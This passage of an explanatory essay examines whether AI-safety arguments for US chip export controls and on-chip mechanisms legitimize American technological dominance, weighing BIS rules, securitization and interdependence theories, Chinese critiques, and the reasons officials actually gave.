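# Do safety arguments for controlling AI chips legitimize US technological dominance?

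## What are AI chip controls, and what does it mean to call them hegemonic?

AI chip controls are rules and technical measures that limit who may buy, rent or run the specialized processors behind modern AI. The most prominent are American. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, has restricted sales of the most powerful chips to China since October 2022, and it has extended the restrictions to more countries and to chips rented over the internet. Some researchers and members of Congress want to go further, with chips that report their location or stop working without authorization.

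Supporters defend these measures on several grounds, including safety. Advanced AI might help people build weapons or might escape human control, and a government that controls the chips has some hope of controlling the systems that run on them. Critics in China and the Global South, along with some people who fear concentrated power, argue that this safety case makes US dominance over AI seem morally justified by presenting measures that keep the US ahead as protection for everyone.

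### Why chips are the thing to control

AI developers need data, algorithms and processing power, known as compute. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) argue that a government that wanted to steer AI would do so through compute, because chips differ physically from the other inputs.

Large amounts of compute are hard to hide because training a leading model takes thousands of chips in a data center that draws a great deal of power. Sastry and colleagues cite a Microsoft site in Iowa, of the type that trained OpenAI's GPT-4, which probably had a capacity above 100 megawatts. By one estimate, only about 140 data centers of that size existed in 2023. Compute is also excludable, meaning that whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it, most crudely by cutting its power. Published algorithms can't be controlled this way,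 and the US government failed when it tried to restrict access to the RSA encryption method in the 1970s. Compute is also easier to quantify than the talent of a research team, since an inspector can count chips and look up their speed.

The supply chain for AI chips also depends on very few companies. According to figures that Sastry and colleagues collected, Nvidia, an American company, designed over 90% of data center graphics chips, the main type of AI chip. TSMC, in Taiwan, had about 90% of the contract manufacturing market for the most advanced chips in 2020, and Samsung had the rest. TSMC depends on machines that print circuit patterns with extreme ultraviolet light. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes these machines, which took decades and billions of dollars to develop. These market shares date from 2020 to 2023, and Sastry and colleagues warned that they could change.

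*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) adds that the key companies are mostly in countries allied with the United States. This matters for the charge of hegemony because chip-based safety rules are workable only if the supply chain is narrow, and that same narrowness means one group of states could control the chips. Even a scheme that many governments designed together would have to work through the same few firms.

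Chip controls have limits. Some specialized models could be dangerous with very little compute, and better algorithms keep reducing the compute that a given capability needs. Controls also give their targets a reason to smuggle chips or build a separate supply chain. Sastry and colleagues list all of these limits and include the concentration of power among the risks.

### Law, hardware and treaty

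Arguments about "chip controls" often run together three things at very different stages of existence.

Export controls are laws that require a government licence before certain goods, software or technology can be exported to certain countries or buyers, or for certain uses. A single government writes them for its own reasons and can change them without other countries' approval.

Hardware-enabled mechanisms are features in a chip, its firmware or its server that let someone verify or limit how or where the chip is used. Most are still proposals, but parts of the technology exist. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for mandatory location checks, points to working prototypes on Nvidia's H100 chip. Nvidia announced a monitoring tool in December 2025 that could indicate which country a customer's chips are in, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). Customers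 choose whether to use it. The Chip Security Act, which would require exported chips to be secured against diversion, is still a bill and would not necessarily put anything new in the chip. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes a March 2026 committee text under which periodic on-site audits could count as the "mechanism".

International verification, also a proposal, would let states check one another's compliance with a shared agreement on AI. Sastry and colleagues discuss an international registry of AI chips, though not all of them endorse it. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that chip features could help states verify limits on military AI.

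The three overlap, which is why people confuse them. The same location-checking circuitry could support a US export rule this year and a treaty ten years from now. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that reliable checks might reduce the need for broad export controls, because a regulator who could see where chips ended up would have less reason to block whole countries. They concede that this might require extremely high confidence in the checks. So an objection to US export policy may not apply to the hardware, and arguing for verification in general does not justify any particular US rule.

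### How a licence, a location check and a usage limit work

An exporter must apply to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) for a licence before shipping a chip if the chip's performance exceeds a threshold in the regulations and the destination is on a list. The BIS rule *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) made the outcome depend on the buyer as well as the destination. Applications to ship to China, Macau or any other destination under a US arms embargo faced a presumption of denial. Applications for the other listed countries had a presumption of approval, unless the buyer or its ultimate parent was headquartered in an embargoed destination. Two companies in the same country could therefore have quite different chances of approval. An explicit licence requirement for data centers that rent large amounts of compute to Chinese companies came only in November 2026.

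Smugglers can ignore licence requirements. O'Gara and colleagues cite evidence of large-scale diversion to controlled countries, which a location check is meant to detect. In the version they describe, a trusted server at a known place sends the chip a challenge over the internet. The chip signs its reply with a secret key that no other chip has, and the server times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply that arrives ten milliseconds after the challenge cannot have come from more than 1,500 kilometers away. Internet traffic is slower than light and takes detours, so the server has to estimate the distance from typical delays. Several servers do this, each estimate defines a circle around its server, and the chip should lie where the circles overlap. An owner can slow the replies down, but a regulator can then assume the chip is somewhere it shouldn't be. A bigger worry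 is that an owner could speed replies up over a private line, making the chip look closer to a server than it is. The most serious threat is that an owner could extract the key and load it onto a different chip in a permitted country. Even a check that works perfectly shows only where the chip is, not who is using it remotely or for what.

A usage limit goes further, since it can switch the chip off. O'Gara and colleagues describe one form, called offline licensing, in which the chip needs a licence to keep running at full speed. This licence is a short piece of signed data, and they stress that it is unrelated to an export licence. It grants a fixed amount of work, which a meter on the chip counts, for instance in clock cycles. When the allowance runs out, the chip slows down or stops until the operator obtains a new licence. The issuer signs each licence with a private key, and the chip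 checks the signature against a matching public key in memory that the owner cannot alter. A serial number prevents the owner from using a licence twice, and a device number prevents its use on another chip. Intel On Demand is a commercial precedent, charging customers to unlock functions of chips they already have. For AI chips the design is much less mature, and resistance to tampering is an open research problem. The design matters politically because whoever holds the signing key decides, each time a licence runs out, whether somebody else's data center keeps running.

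### Counting chips in TPP

US thresholds use a unit called total processing performance, or TPP. BIS defines it as

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation,

added up over all the processing units on the chip. MacTOPS is the peak number of multiply-accumulate steps (multiply two numbers, add a third) that the chip can perform in a second, in trillions. By industry convention each such step counts as two operations, hence the 2, and so "2 × MacTOPS" is normally just the speed on the manufacturer's datasheet. The bit length is the size of the numbers that the chip multiplies. A chip can often work about twice as fast on numbers half as long, so multiplying speed by length keeps the score roughly level across formats. Where the formats give different scores, the highest counts.

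The H100, which serves as the usual yardstick for AI compute, makes a good worked example. Nvidia advertises 1,979 trillion 16-bit operations a second for the faster version of the chip. That figure assumes sparsity, a shortcut that skips some of the zeros in the data, and the BIS definition excludes the shortcut. Without it the speed is half, as the University of Tübingen's *H100* specification page notes; Glenn Lockwood, who publishes reference notes on computing hardware, lists 989.4 trillion. Then

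989.4 × 16 ≈ 15,800 TPP.

The main threshold in the 2023 rule is a TPP of 4,800, and an H100 has more than three times that. The rule can also cover a smaller chip with a TPP of 1,600 or more if it has enough performance per square millimeter.

Dividing a larger TPP figure by 15,800 converts it to H100-equivalents. The November 2026 rule on remote access, for example, applies above 12,000,000 TPP, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). That is about 760 H100s. The conversion is rough because TPP measures peak arithmetic and leaves out memory. Nvidia's H200, which Lockwood lists as the same processor with more and faster memory, therefore gets the same score as the H100, although it is better for many jobs.

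### Timeline

- 7 October 2022: BIS releases its first controls on advanced AI chips.
- January 2025: the Bureau of Industry and Security issues the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system with three tiers of countries.
- May 2025: BIS announces that it will not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule.
- January 2026: new licensing reopens a path for H200 sales to China, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026).
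- 19 November 2026: the BIS rule on remote access takes effect and rescinds most of the AI Diffusion Rule.
- 3 December 2026: the chair of the Senate Banking Committee backs adding chip bills to the annual defense bill, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

### Two meanings of "hegemony"

People who call this system hegemonic may be describing it or condemning it, and the two need different evidence.

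In the descriptive sense, technological hegemony is one state's power to set the terms on which others may obtain and use a key technology. Much of the system of controls described above fits this definition. Since November 2026, a Brazilian company that wants advanced Nvidia chips from a factory in Taiwan has generally needed permission from Washington, and neither Brazil nor Taiwan can grant it instead. A supporter of the controls can accept this description, and probably should. How far the power reaches is still an open question. The answer depends on how many chips smugglers move, how good the alternatives to Nvidia are, and whether the market shares of the early 2020s last, among other things.

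When critics use "hegemonic" as an accusation, they also mean that the power is illegitimate. Market shares can't establish this, so critics need another reason, such as that the people under the rules had no say in them or that the danger is too slight to justify the burden. Power can be hegemonic in the descriptive sense without being illegitimate. Control over nuclear materials is also very unequal, for example, but many states without nuclear weapons have accepted it by treaty. Conversely, a government may impose a control in order to dominate others but gain little real power over them because smuggling defeats it.

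The charge against safety arguments is that they legitimize US dominance, meaning that they make it appear justified to the people who are subject to it or who must support it. An argument can have that effect whether or not the person making it is sincere. Evidence that US officials or AI researchers honestly fear catastrophe is therefore relevant to the charge but not enough to refute it.

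## How could a safety argument legitimize dominance?

Set out in steps, the charge goes roughly like this:

1. Chip controls give the United States the power to decide which other countries can get the means to build advanced AI.
2. Those countries would resist the controls more if the stated purpose were to keep the United States ahead, and so would the allies, companies and voters whose help the controls need.
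3. Safety arguments present the controls as protection against a danger to everyone, which weakens the resistance.
4. The power is unjustified, because the people under it had no say in it and the danger does not require that the United States hold it.
5. So safety arguments make an unjustified dominance appear justified.

No step depends on AI being harmless. The second and third steps are about how people respond to reasons, so knowing more about AI won't settle them. The moral objection depends mostly on the fourth step. A critic who skips it has described a persuasive argument for a powerful country's policy without explaining why that is objectionable.

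### Intent, function and effect

Critics can mean three different things by the charge, and evidence for one may be useless for another.

The claim about intent is that officials wanted dominance and used safety as a pretext. Speeches are poor evidence for this, since officials would give the same speech whether or not they believed it. Private memos would be better evidence, as would cases in which officials had to choose between safety and national advantage.

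The claim about function is that safety arguments, even if sincere, win support for controls that officials want for other reasons. To show this, a critic has to find someone, such as a senator or an allied trade minister, whose support mattered and who would have withheld it without the safety argument. If the controls would have been adopted on military grounds alone, the safety argument made no difference to their adoption, however often officials repeated it.

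The claim about effect is that controls entrench US dominance, whatever anyone intended. The evidence is mostly economic: where the chips end up, how fast rivals find substitutes, and whether the US lead is larger than it would have been without controls. Proving this claim would show that the controls are hegemonic in the descriptive sense, but not that safety arguments help to justify them.

The five-step argument depends on the claim about function and on enough of the claim about effect to support its first step, but not on the claim about intent.

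### Naming a threat

In their 1998 book *Security: A New Framework for Analysis*, the political scientists Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde gave the best-known account of how talk of danger expands state power, a process they called securitization. According to Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025), it starts when someone with authority declares that a thing with a claim to survival, the "referent object", faces an existential threat. If the relevant audience accepts this, the speaker can take emergency measures outside the normal rules. If not, the declaration is only a "securitizing move".

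Wæver argued in *Securitization and Desecuritization* that when a state calls something a security problem, it claims a special right whose limits the state and its elites define. He thought self-serving use of this right was hard to avoid.

The November 2026 rule on remote access to chips is an example of the special treatment. BIS issued it as an interim final rule, so it took effect before the agency had considered public comments. US agencies normally take comments first, but Congress has exempted export controls from that requirement. The rule only partly fits the theory, because Buzan and his co-authors had in mind things like the use of force, and a published licensing rule that companies can lobby against is much closer to ordinary politics. A revised version of the theory by the political scientist Rita Floyd fits better. She argues in *Security and the Environment* that securitization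 has happened once the relevant actor changes its behavior and cites the threat as the reason.

Wæver also argued, less famously, that the concept of security refers to the state, and that nobody has a comparably clear idea of "global security". Describing a problem in security terms therefore evokes threat and defense, and gives the state a leading role. If he was right, a warning about AI can change its meaning when an export-control agency takes it up. A researcher may warn that AI endangers humanity, but the agency's mandate is national security, so it sets out to protect the United States. This can happen without anyone lying, and it is probably the most plausible way the claim about function could be true.

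Securitization theory can't show that the danger is exaggerated. Floyd quotes Buzan and his co-authors saying that they do not try to decide whether a threat is real. A government that mobilized against a real approaching asteroid would also be securitizing it.

### Chokepoints and surveillance

Securitization explains how a state gets permission to use power over others. Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponized Interdependence*, trace the power itself to the shape of economic networks. Businesses seek economies of scale and tend to join whatever network others have already joined. As a result, a few hubs end up with most of the connections, and these hubs are mostly in rich countries, especially the United States. A state with legal authority over a hub can watch what passes through it. Farrell and Newman call this the panopticon effect, after Jeremy Bentham's design for a building in which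 one observer could see everybody. The state can also cut others off from the hub, which they call the chokepoint effect.

To exploit a hub, a state needs both legal authority over it and domestic institutions that can make use of it. Farrell and Newman contrast financial messaging with the internet. The United States and its allies could together monitor financial messaging and exclude others from it. On the internet, the United States could gather information without its allies' consent, but it had no domestic institutions for cutting another country out.

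A BIS licence requirement is a chokepoint because it lets Washington block chip exports. A location check on exported chips would add a panopticon effect by letting Washington see where they are. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that reliable location checks might reduce the need for broad export bans. Washington would then give up some power to exclude in return for more power to observe. A country that currently can't get the chips might well accept that deal, but it would still be dependent on the US.

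Applying Farrell and Newman's theory to chips extends it beyond finance and the internet, the cases they studied in detail. They mention supply chains only as an area where anecdotal evidence suggests a similar pattern. They also exclude markets for commodities with many suppliers, so the theory will apply less well to chips if buyers find good alternatives to Nvidia and TSMC.

Of the theories behind the charge, this one gives the most support to the claim about effect, and it doesn't depend on anyone having bad intentions. Companies built these networks to make money, and states later found a use for them. Good intentions are therefore less reassuring, because an official who sets up location checks purely to catch smugglers will leave them to successors who may want to use them for something else.

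### Moral and self-interested backers

In the 1970s the economist Bruce Yandle reviewed proposed US regulations for the government. He expected companies to oppose costly rules but found that they sometimes feared losing them. Yandle (1983), in *Bootleggers and Baptists*, explained this using the example of laws that close bars on Sundays. Baptists campaign for the laws on moral grounds. Bootleggers, who sell alcohol illegally, support the laws because they close legal competitors for a day. Yandle thought such arrangements succeed best when the "solution" to a widely shared public concern also moves money toward a particular group. The Baptists can be sincere and need not know the bootleggers exist.

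Yandle later called the theory crude in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect*, and it needs some care when applied to chips. Nvidia, the most obvious suspect, doesn't fit the role of bootlegger, because controls reduce its sales. Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025) reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, personally lobbied President Trump to drop a ban on selling China the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier US limits. AI developers that compete with Chinese ones are better candidates, as are security agencies whose importance grows with the rivalry. Some organizations could be both bootleggers and Baptists. The AI company Anthropic warns of catastrophic risks, and its chief executive has argued for export controls, but it also competes with Chinese developers.

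The H20 episode is a fair test of the bootleggers-and-Baptists theory, which predicts that a policy will weaken when the companies that profit from it withdraw their support. Phenomenal World describes an alliance between national-security hawks and large technology companies that held as long as controls seemed compatible with profit. In March 2025, when the administration asked for public comments on its AI strategy, no major technology company proposed giving China access to leading American AI hardware. By that summer the companies' interests had shifted, and the administration allowed H20 sales to resume over the protests of security experts and former officials. This outcome fits the theory and suggests that the moral case alone was not sustaining the policy.

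This is much weaker evidence about AI safety in particular, because the protesters' letter warned of danger to America's "economic and military edge". If the protesters played the role of the Baptists, the argument they supplied was about national advantage.

### The ladder

In *Kicking Away the Ladder* (2002), a book on development policy, the economist Ha-Joon Chang argued that Britain, the United States and other rich countries used tariffs and subsidies while they were industrializing, then pressed poorer countries to do without them. The title comes from the nineteenth-century economist Friedrich List, who compared this to climbing to the top and kicking away the ladder. Wu Ying and Shen Wei (2025), legal scholars at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, similarly write in *被围困的全球化* ("Globalization under Siege") that developed countries spent a long time building national industries through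 mercantilist policy before they began to guard the resulting lead.

US chip policy in 2022 looks like a good example. In August President Biden signed the CHIPS and Science Act, which provided about $52 billion in subsidies for the American semiconductor industry, and in October BIS restricted China's access to advanced chips.

The comparison with Chang's argument is loose. Chang accused rich countries of hypocrisy for telling poor ones not to use policies that had worked for them. Washington openly subsidized its own industry, and it withheld a product rather than discouraging a policy. For a country as large as China, losing access to foreign chips may even work somewhat like one of Chang's tariffs, since it guarantees customers for domestic chipmakers. Phenomenal World argues that the restrictions were at least as likely to have spurred Chinese innovation as to have contained it. Chang's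 argument is stronger for countries with no chip industry to protect, because they don't get this benefit. Phenomenal World argues that American and Chinese suppliers offer these countries leased access to AI platforms, with little chance to learn how to build their own.

A safety rule could limit every country to the same level of AI capability, rather than deny other countries the means that the leading ones used to advance. Countries already near that limit would still mind it least.

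### "Technological hegemonism"

Wu and Shen define technological hegemonism as the effort of technologically established states to obstruct competitors by suppressing and containing them. They treat it as a form of technological nationalism, which they call self-strengthening or defensive in countries that are catching up and offensive in countries that are ahead.

Wu and Shen describe three recent developments. Governments have stretched "national security" to cover more and more of the economy. They have recast technical competition as a contest between democratic and authoritarian values, which Wu and Shen regard as an attempt to make suppression look reasonable and legitimate. And the United States has moved from acting alone to acting through small groups of allies, as in its 2023 agreement with the Netherlands and Japan to restrict exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment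 to China.

Wu and Shen's best historical evidence concerns Japan. When Japanese semiconductor companies threatened the US lead in the 1980s, Washington restricted Japanese imports and cooperation, and the two governments signed a semiconductor agreement. Wu and Shen date the decline of Japan's industry from that agreement. The timing doesn't prove that the agreement caused the decline. But the case counts against the view that US chip policy toward China is only about safety, because Washington imposed the earlier restrictions on a democratic ally at a time when AI was not a concern.

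Wu and Shen are less convincing when they treat the intent behind US policy as more or less plain. Their evidence is a pattern of measures, which doesn't show what officials would have done if the danger had been smaller. They also cite a US Chamber of Commerce estimate that the American semiconductor industry would lose $83 billion a year and 124,000 jobs under a complete ban on chip sales to China. The Chamber represents business, and the actual controls fall well short of a complete ban, but a policy with losses of that kind is still hard to explain as simple commercial greed.

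The definition is also one-sided, because only a state that is already ahead can practice technological hegemonism. China's 2023 restrictions on gallium and germanium exports therefore count as a response to coercion. Wu and Shen also recommend that China make itself indispensable to global supply chains. Farrell and Newman would see a chokepoint in both cases.

Wu and Shen accuse the United States of misusing arguments about national security and democratic values, not AI safety. On safety, they sound rather like the people who use it to argue for chip controls. They list AI among technologies that could end the world and say that its unconstrained development would have terrible consequences. They complain that rivalry makes the danger worse, because countries that develop AI in parallel and regulate it alone can't manage a shared risk.

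### What follows if the United States benefits

Much of the suspicion about safety arguments arises because chip controls benefit the United States. That is a good reason to examine the arguments more closely, but it doesn't make them false, just as a vaccine can work even if its maker profits from it. Whether AI is dangerous, and whether limiting chips makes it less so, depends on facts about AI and chips.

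Because the safety argument benefits the US, hearing US officials make it is almost worthless as evidence that it is sound, but the benefit isn't evidence that it is unsound. Suppose, for illustration, that someone thinks the argument is as likely to be sound as not. Officials would make it with probability 0.95 if it were sound and, because it suits them, 0.90 if it were unsound. Hearing them make it then multiplies the odds that it is sound by 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06, which raises the probability from 50% to about 51%. If the benefit were evidence against the argument, the probability would have fallen below 50%.

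Because the US gains from chip controls, it is sensible to check whether those who don't gain also see a danger in AI. The Chinese government has reason to dislike the controls, and it takes the danger seriously. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) notes that China's National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics. This supports the premise that AI could cause a catastrophe, but not the further premise that American chip controls would prevent one.

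Who benefits from a security policy might be better evidence about motives, and Floyd argues that it gives vital clues to what policymakers intended. She infers that they meant to protect what they called threatened if they acted on the threat they declared, and that they were serving themselves if they didn't. Her main example is the Clinton administration, which described environmental problems as a security threat to Americans but, in her analysis, did not act accordingly.

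This test is difficult to apply to chips because the United States may be both the party declaring the threat and the party under threat. If officials say that a control protects US national security, an American advantage is what they promised. If they say that it protects humanity, one would expect it to protect people in other countries too. A critic therefore has to establish which claim officials made before using the mismatch as evidence.

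Both withholding chips and selling them can serve US dominance. In 2025 the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, defended looser controls by arguing that Chinese developers would "get addicted" to American technology, according to Phenomenal World. If a critic treats both policies as evidence that chip policy serves US dominance, no chip policy could count against that claim.

### How a true argument can still mislead

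A safety argument can be true and still legitimize dominance. Wæver quotes Thomas Hobbes, who argued in the seventeenth century that a ruler responsible for peace and defense must also be the judge of how to achieve them. Hobbes was right that civil war is terrible, but many people who agreed with him about that have denied that it gives one ruler an unlimited right to decide what safety requires.

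Safety arguments for chip controls show at most that someone should limit access to very large amounts of compute, not that the US Commerce Department should do it or that a Brazilian company should have no say in the rules it must follow. A scheme with shared authority might give the same protection, in which case the safety argument would support it equally well. But the audience may still take the argument as a case for the existing arrangement, so a true argument, sincerely made, can legitimize an unjust arrangement.

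Some American advocates argue that US leadership is the route to safety. Leopold Aschenbrenner, formerly of OpenAI, held in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* that the United States must lead and use its lead to enforce safety norms on everyone else. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in early 2025 that if China could not get millions of chips, only the United States and its allies would have the most capable models, at least for a time, and that this lead might last.

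These arguments move from national security to international security, but protecting one state doesn't always make the world safer. Critical Legal Thinking describes the classic reason, the security dilemma. One state acts to protect itself, others can't tell whether it is preparing to attack, and their precautions leave everybody less safe. A rival that expects to live permanently under American AI has a strong motive to race, and developers in a race have less time for safety work. Some theorists of great-power politics think war is most likely when a rising state challenges a dominant one, though others dispute this. Dominance may also give a state less control than its advocates expect. In 1998, near the height of its power, the United States could not stop India and Pakistan from testing nuclear weapons.

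The objection is to treating an American lead as the goal, and it doesn't rule out export controls. Narrower limits on dangerous capabilities could exist alongside cooperation with China. The Australia Group, an arrangement among governments, has coordinated controls on materials for chemical and biological weapons since 1985, and China is still an important part of the global biotechnology economy.

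Defenders can answer that a cooperative world isn't an option. If the realistic alternative is that an authoritarian government gets the most powerful AI first, unequal control by the United States might be the safest arrangement available, including for people who had no say in it. That would be a serious reply to the fourth step of the argument. It would hold only while no fairer arrangement was feasible, and it would give the United States a reason to help build one.

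## What part have safety arguments played in making US chip policy?

US officials mostly didn't use safety arguments in the documents that launched and renewed the chip controls. If those arguments had won support for controls that officials wanted for other reasons, officials would probably have used them in public.

### The reasons officials gave

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began its October 2022 rule with 13 paragraphs of background. Eight contain military reasons. BIS wrote that China was using advanced computing to speed up military planning, to run autonomous systems for jobs such as jamming, and to design nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles. In three of the eight, BIS also raised human rights concerns, including AI surveillance of Chinese citizens. In the 13 paragraphs, BIS did not mention AI escaping human control or helping terrorists, or give American economic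 leadership as a reason.

The count depends on how one classifies the repeated mentions of weapons of mass destruction. BIS worried that the Chinese state would use fast computers to model nuclear explosions and missile flights. That worry would exist without modern AI, so it belongs with the military reasons, even though such weapons are catastrophic.

Three weeks earlier, President Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, had made leadership the main theme when he set out the administration's technology strategy in *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan at the Special Competitive Studies Project Global Emerging Technologies Summit* (2022). He said the United States had previously tried to stay a couple of generations ahead of its competitors in certain technologies, but that this was no longer enough. For the best processors and memory, the country now had to keep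 "as large of a lead as possible". He spoke of American leadership in technology six times, military or battlefield capabilities four times and human rights twice, but gave no AI-safety reason.

Critics are right to emphasize that sentence. A policy meant to prevent a particular danger has a natural stopping point at the level of capability where the danger begins, whereas a policy of seeking the largest possible lead has no such limit. But Sullivan was discussing industrial strategy in general, so one would expect him to talk about leadership more than an export-control agency would.

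The Trump administration justified chip controls more bluntly. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) makes the case in two sentences. It says that advanced compute enables "both economic dynamism and novel military capabilities", so denying it to adversaries is a matter of geostrategic competition and national security. One page later, the plan warns of catastrophic risks, saying that the most powerful models might help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological and nuclear weapons. It proposes that the government test the models for these risks, but it doesn't mention chips there or use the risks to justify the controls.

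| Kind of reason | October 2022 rule (paragraphs, out of 13) | Sullivan's speech (mentions) | AI Action Plan's case for chip controls (mentions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military | 8 | 4 | 1 |
| Human rights | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Economic or technological leadership | 0 | 6 | 1 |
| Catastrophic risk from AI | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The columns use different units, so only the zeros compare well. The military and leadership rows are also less distinct than they look. Sullivan called leadership in computing a national security imperative, and Congress had already treated American leadership in science and manufacturing as a requirement of national security in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018.

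In the plan's introduction on its website, the White House describes the United States as being in "a race to achieve global dominance" in AI. On a companion page, *AI Action Plan*, it adds that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set the global standards. That is close to the descriptive definition of technological hegemony. It supports critics who say that the policy aims at dominance, but makes it harder to argue that safety language makes the dominance acceptable, because the administration stated that aim openly.

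### How on-chip proposals reached Washington

The Bureau of Industry and Security came closer to a safety argument in October 2023, when it tightened the controls. It now wrote about "frontier AI" and large "dual-use AI foundation models" with "capabilities of concern", terms that AI governance researchers were also using. It still tied the danger to China's military, listing uses from automatic target recognition to cyberattacks.

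BIS also asked the public for technical ways to stop exported chips from training the largest models, and offered to exempt chips that had them. In its example, up to 256 AI chips could exchange data freely with each other, but the group's data exchange with anything outside it would be capped at one gigabyte a second in at least one direction. A cryptographic signature would verify that each chip belonged to the group. A customer could then train small or medium models but couldn't join many groups together to train a very large one. This is probably the clearest sign of compute governance's influence on a US chip rule, since it limits training by scale instead of by the buyer's nationality.

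The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published its first detailed report on such mechanisms, *Secure, Governable Chips*, in January 2024. BIS had already been asking about them for three months, so it can't have got the idea from the report, but the report did give policymakers a developed version of it. That December, CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024) drew on the research to recommend technical standards, federal money for hardware security, and a promise that new export restrictions would not apply to chips with approved features.

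In its paper, CNAS warned that irresponsible actors could use AI for cyberattacks, biological weapons design and mass surveillance, and it mentioned verifying future international agreements. It also told policymakers that blanket controls encourage foreign firms to remove American companies from their supply chains, which would reduce US leverage later, and that better-targeted controls would protect that leverage. The paper could have won support from people who cared only about safety and from people who cared only about American advantage.

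Dean Ball, a policy analyst, observed in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that on-chip mechanisms had been proposed mostly as ways to limit or deny AI capabilities to America's adversaries. He also noticed a change in the case for export controls. Leading proponents tended to agree that the controls would not stop China from building frontier models, and argued instead that they would deny China the economy-wide benefits of using AI on a large scale. That is a much weaker safety argument. If a single frontier model can do catastrophic harm, a policy that lets China build one but makes it harder to deploy AI in offices and factories is aimed at something other than preventing that harm.

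CNAS's December paper described location verification, limits on communication between chips, and offline licensing. Only location verification made much progress in Washington. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and two months later the White House told agencies to explore location verification to keep chips out of "countries of concern". The other two mechanisms, which could restrict dangerous training anywhere, stopped getting attention.

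Politicians probably chose partly by keeping what served rivalry with China and discarding what served safety. But technical readiness would have produced the same selection, because CNAS had itself singled out location verification as ready to implement, while the more ambitious mechanisms needed years of research.

### A safety organization's case for dominance

The Center for AI Safety is best known for a one-sentence statement in 2023 that called reducing the risk of human extinction from AI a global priority. *Why America Needs the Chip Security Act*, the center's campaign page for the bill, does not mention extinction, loss of control over AI, or terrorism.

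The page opens with a quotation from Cotton about keeping chips from "the Chinese Communists". It then cites the tracking of Uyghurs, US chips found in Russian weapons, and an American company that paid $140 million after its software ended up in Chinese hypersonic-missile simulations. A long section on "the AI race" follows. The center says that the United States has 75% of the world's AI supercomputing capacity and China 15%, and that this lead compounds into a broader economic advantage. It also cites an estimate that smugglers moved 140,000 advanced chips into China in 2024. It argues that with location checks, Washington could approve more exports. Other countries would then buy American chips instead of Chinese ones, which the center says is how American AI "stays dominant globally".

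This is evidence for the critics, because an organization founded to reduce catastrophic risk has asked Congress for a control, arguing in part that it will keep American AI dominant. A reader in Brasília or Beijing who sees the page has little reason to believe that the safety movement is independent of US strategy. The center's reputation may also reassure people who would distrust the same argument from a defense contractor.

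But the page contains no safety argument, so it doesn't show that one legitimized anything. If anything, the center borrowed the argument for national advantage, apparently because it thought this would persuade Congress when warnings about extinction wouldn't. It also isn't clear from the page why the center wants the bill. Its staff may value location checks as a first step toward verifying an international agreement, or they may believe that an American lead is the safest outcome.

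### Triolo's account

Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, gives safety ideas a much larger role. In *A Costly Illusion of Control*, a 2025 article in the Cairo Review, he traces the controls to compute governance, the idea that restricting hardware is a way to control AI, and to enthusiasm in Washington for "choke point technologies". He thinks that in 2021 and 2022 a general concern about the misuse of AI narrowed into a concern that one authoritarian state might misuse it or use it to gain a decisive strategic advantage.

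Triolo's evidence is mostly about people and money. Open Philanthropy, a foundation whose co-founder also helped fund Anthropic, was a major donor to the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a Washington research center. Triolo calls CSET an early driver of the focus on China and choke points. Several former CSET officials joined the White House and the Commerce Department. He writes that they drove the export controls and heavily influenced Sullivan.

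These links make it plausible that safety ideas reached the officials who wrote the rules, but we can't tell from them which ideas persuaded those officials. By Triolo's description, CSET supplied the argument about choke points as well as the interest in AI, and an official could accept the choke-point argument without worrying about AI escaping human control. Triolo also complains that the official justification for the controls relied on China's "military-civil fusion" and on supercomputers that could model weapons. If he is right about both the influence and the justification, safety arguments helped persuade officials in private, while the government defended the controls publicly on military grounds. That would be almost the reverse of the charge that safety arguments make dominance look respectable, though safety advocates would still have helped to bring the controls about.

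Triolo also argues that US policy damages safety itself. He writes that guardrails can't be global without China, and that US policy has blocked progress toward global ones. Blacklisting leading Chinese AI organizations complicates their attendance at international conferences. He expects worse if either side believes the other is close to artificial general intelligence. Governments might then consider attacking data centers, or Beijing might move against Taiwan, where the most advanced chips are made. He points out that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned in 2017 that a US-China race could create "the perfect storm for safety catastrophes" but now favors winning such a race.

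Triolo argues persuasively that the controls made cooperation harder, but less persuasively that they blocked it. The most serious diplomatic effort he describes is the series of summits that began at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023, a year after the first controls and a week after BIS published the tightened ones. China attended the first summit and signed its declaration. Triolo himself reports that much progress followed over the next 18 months, and that China presented its own AI safety institute in Paris in February 2025. Mistrust between the US and Chinese governments also had many other causes.

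### Backers who needed no safety argument

The obvious reply to Triolo is that the controls had enough support without any help from people worried about AI.

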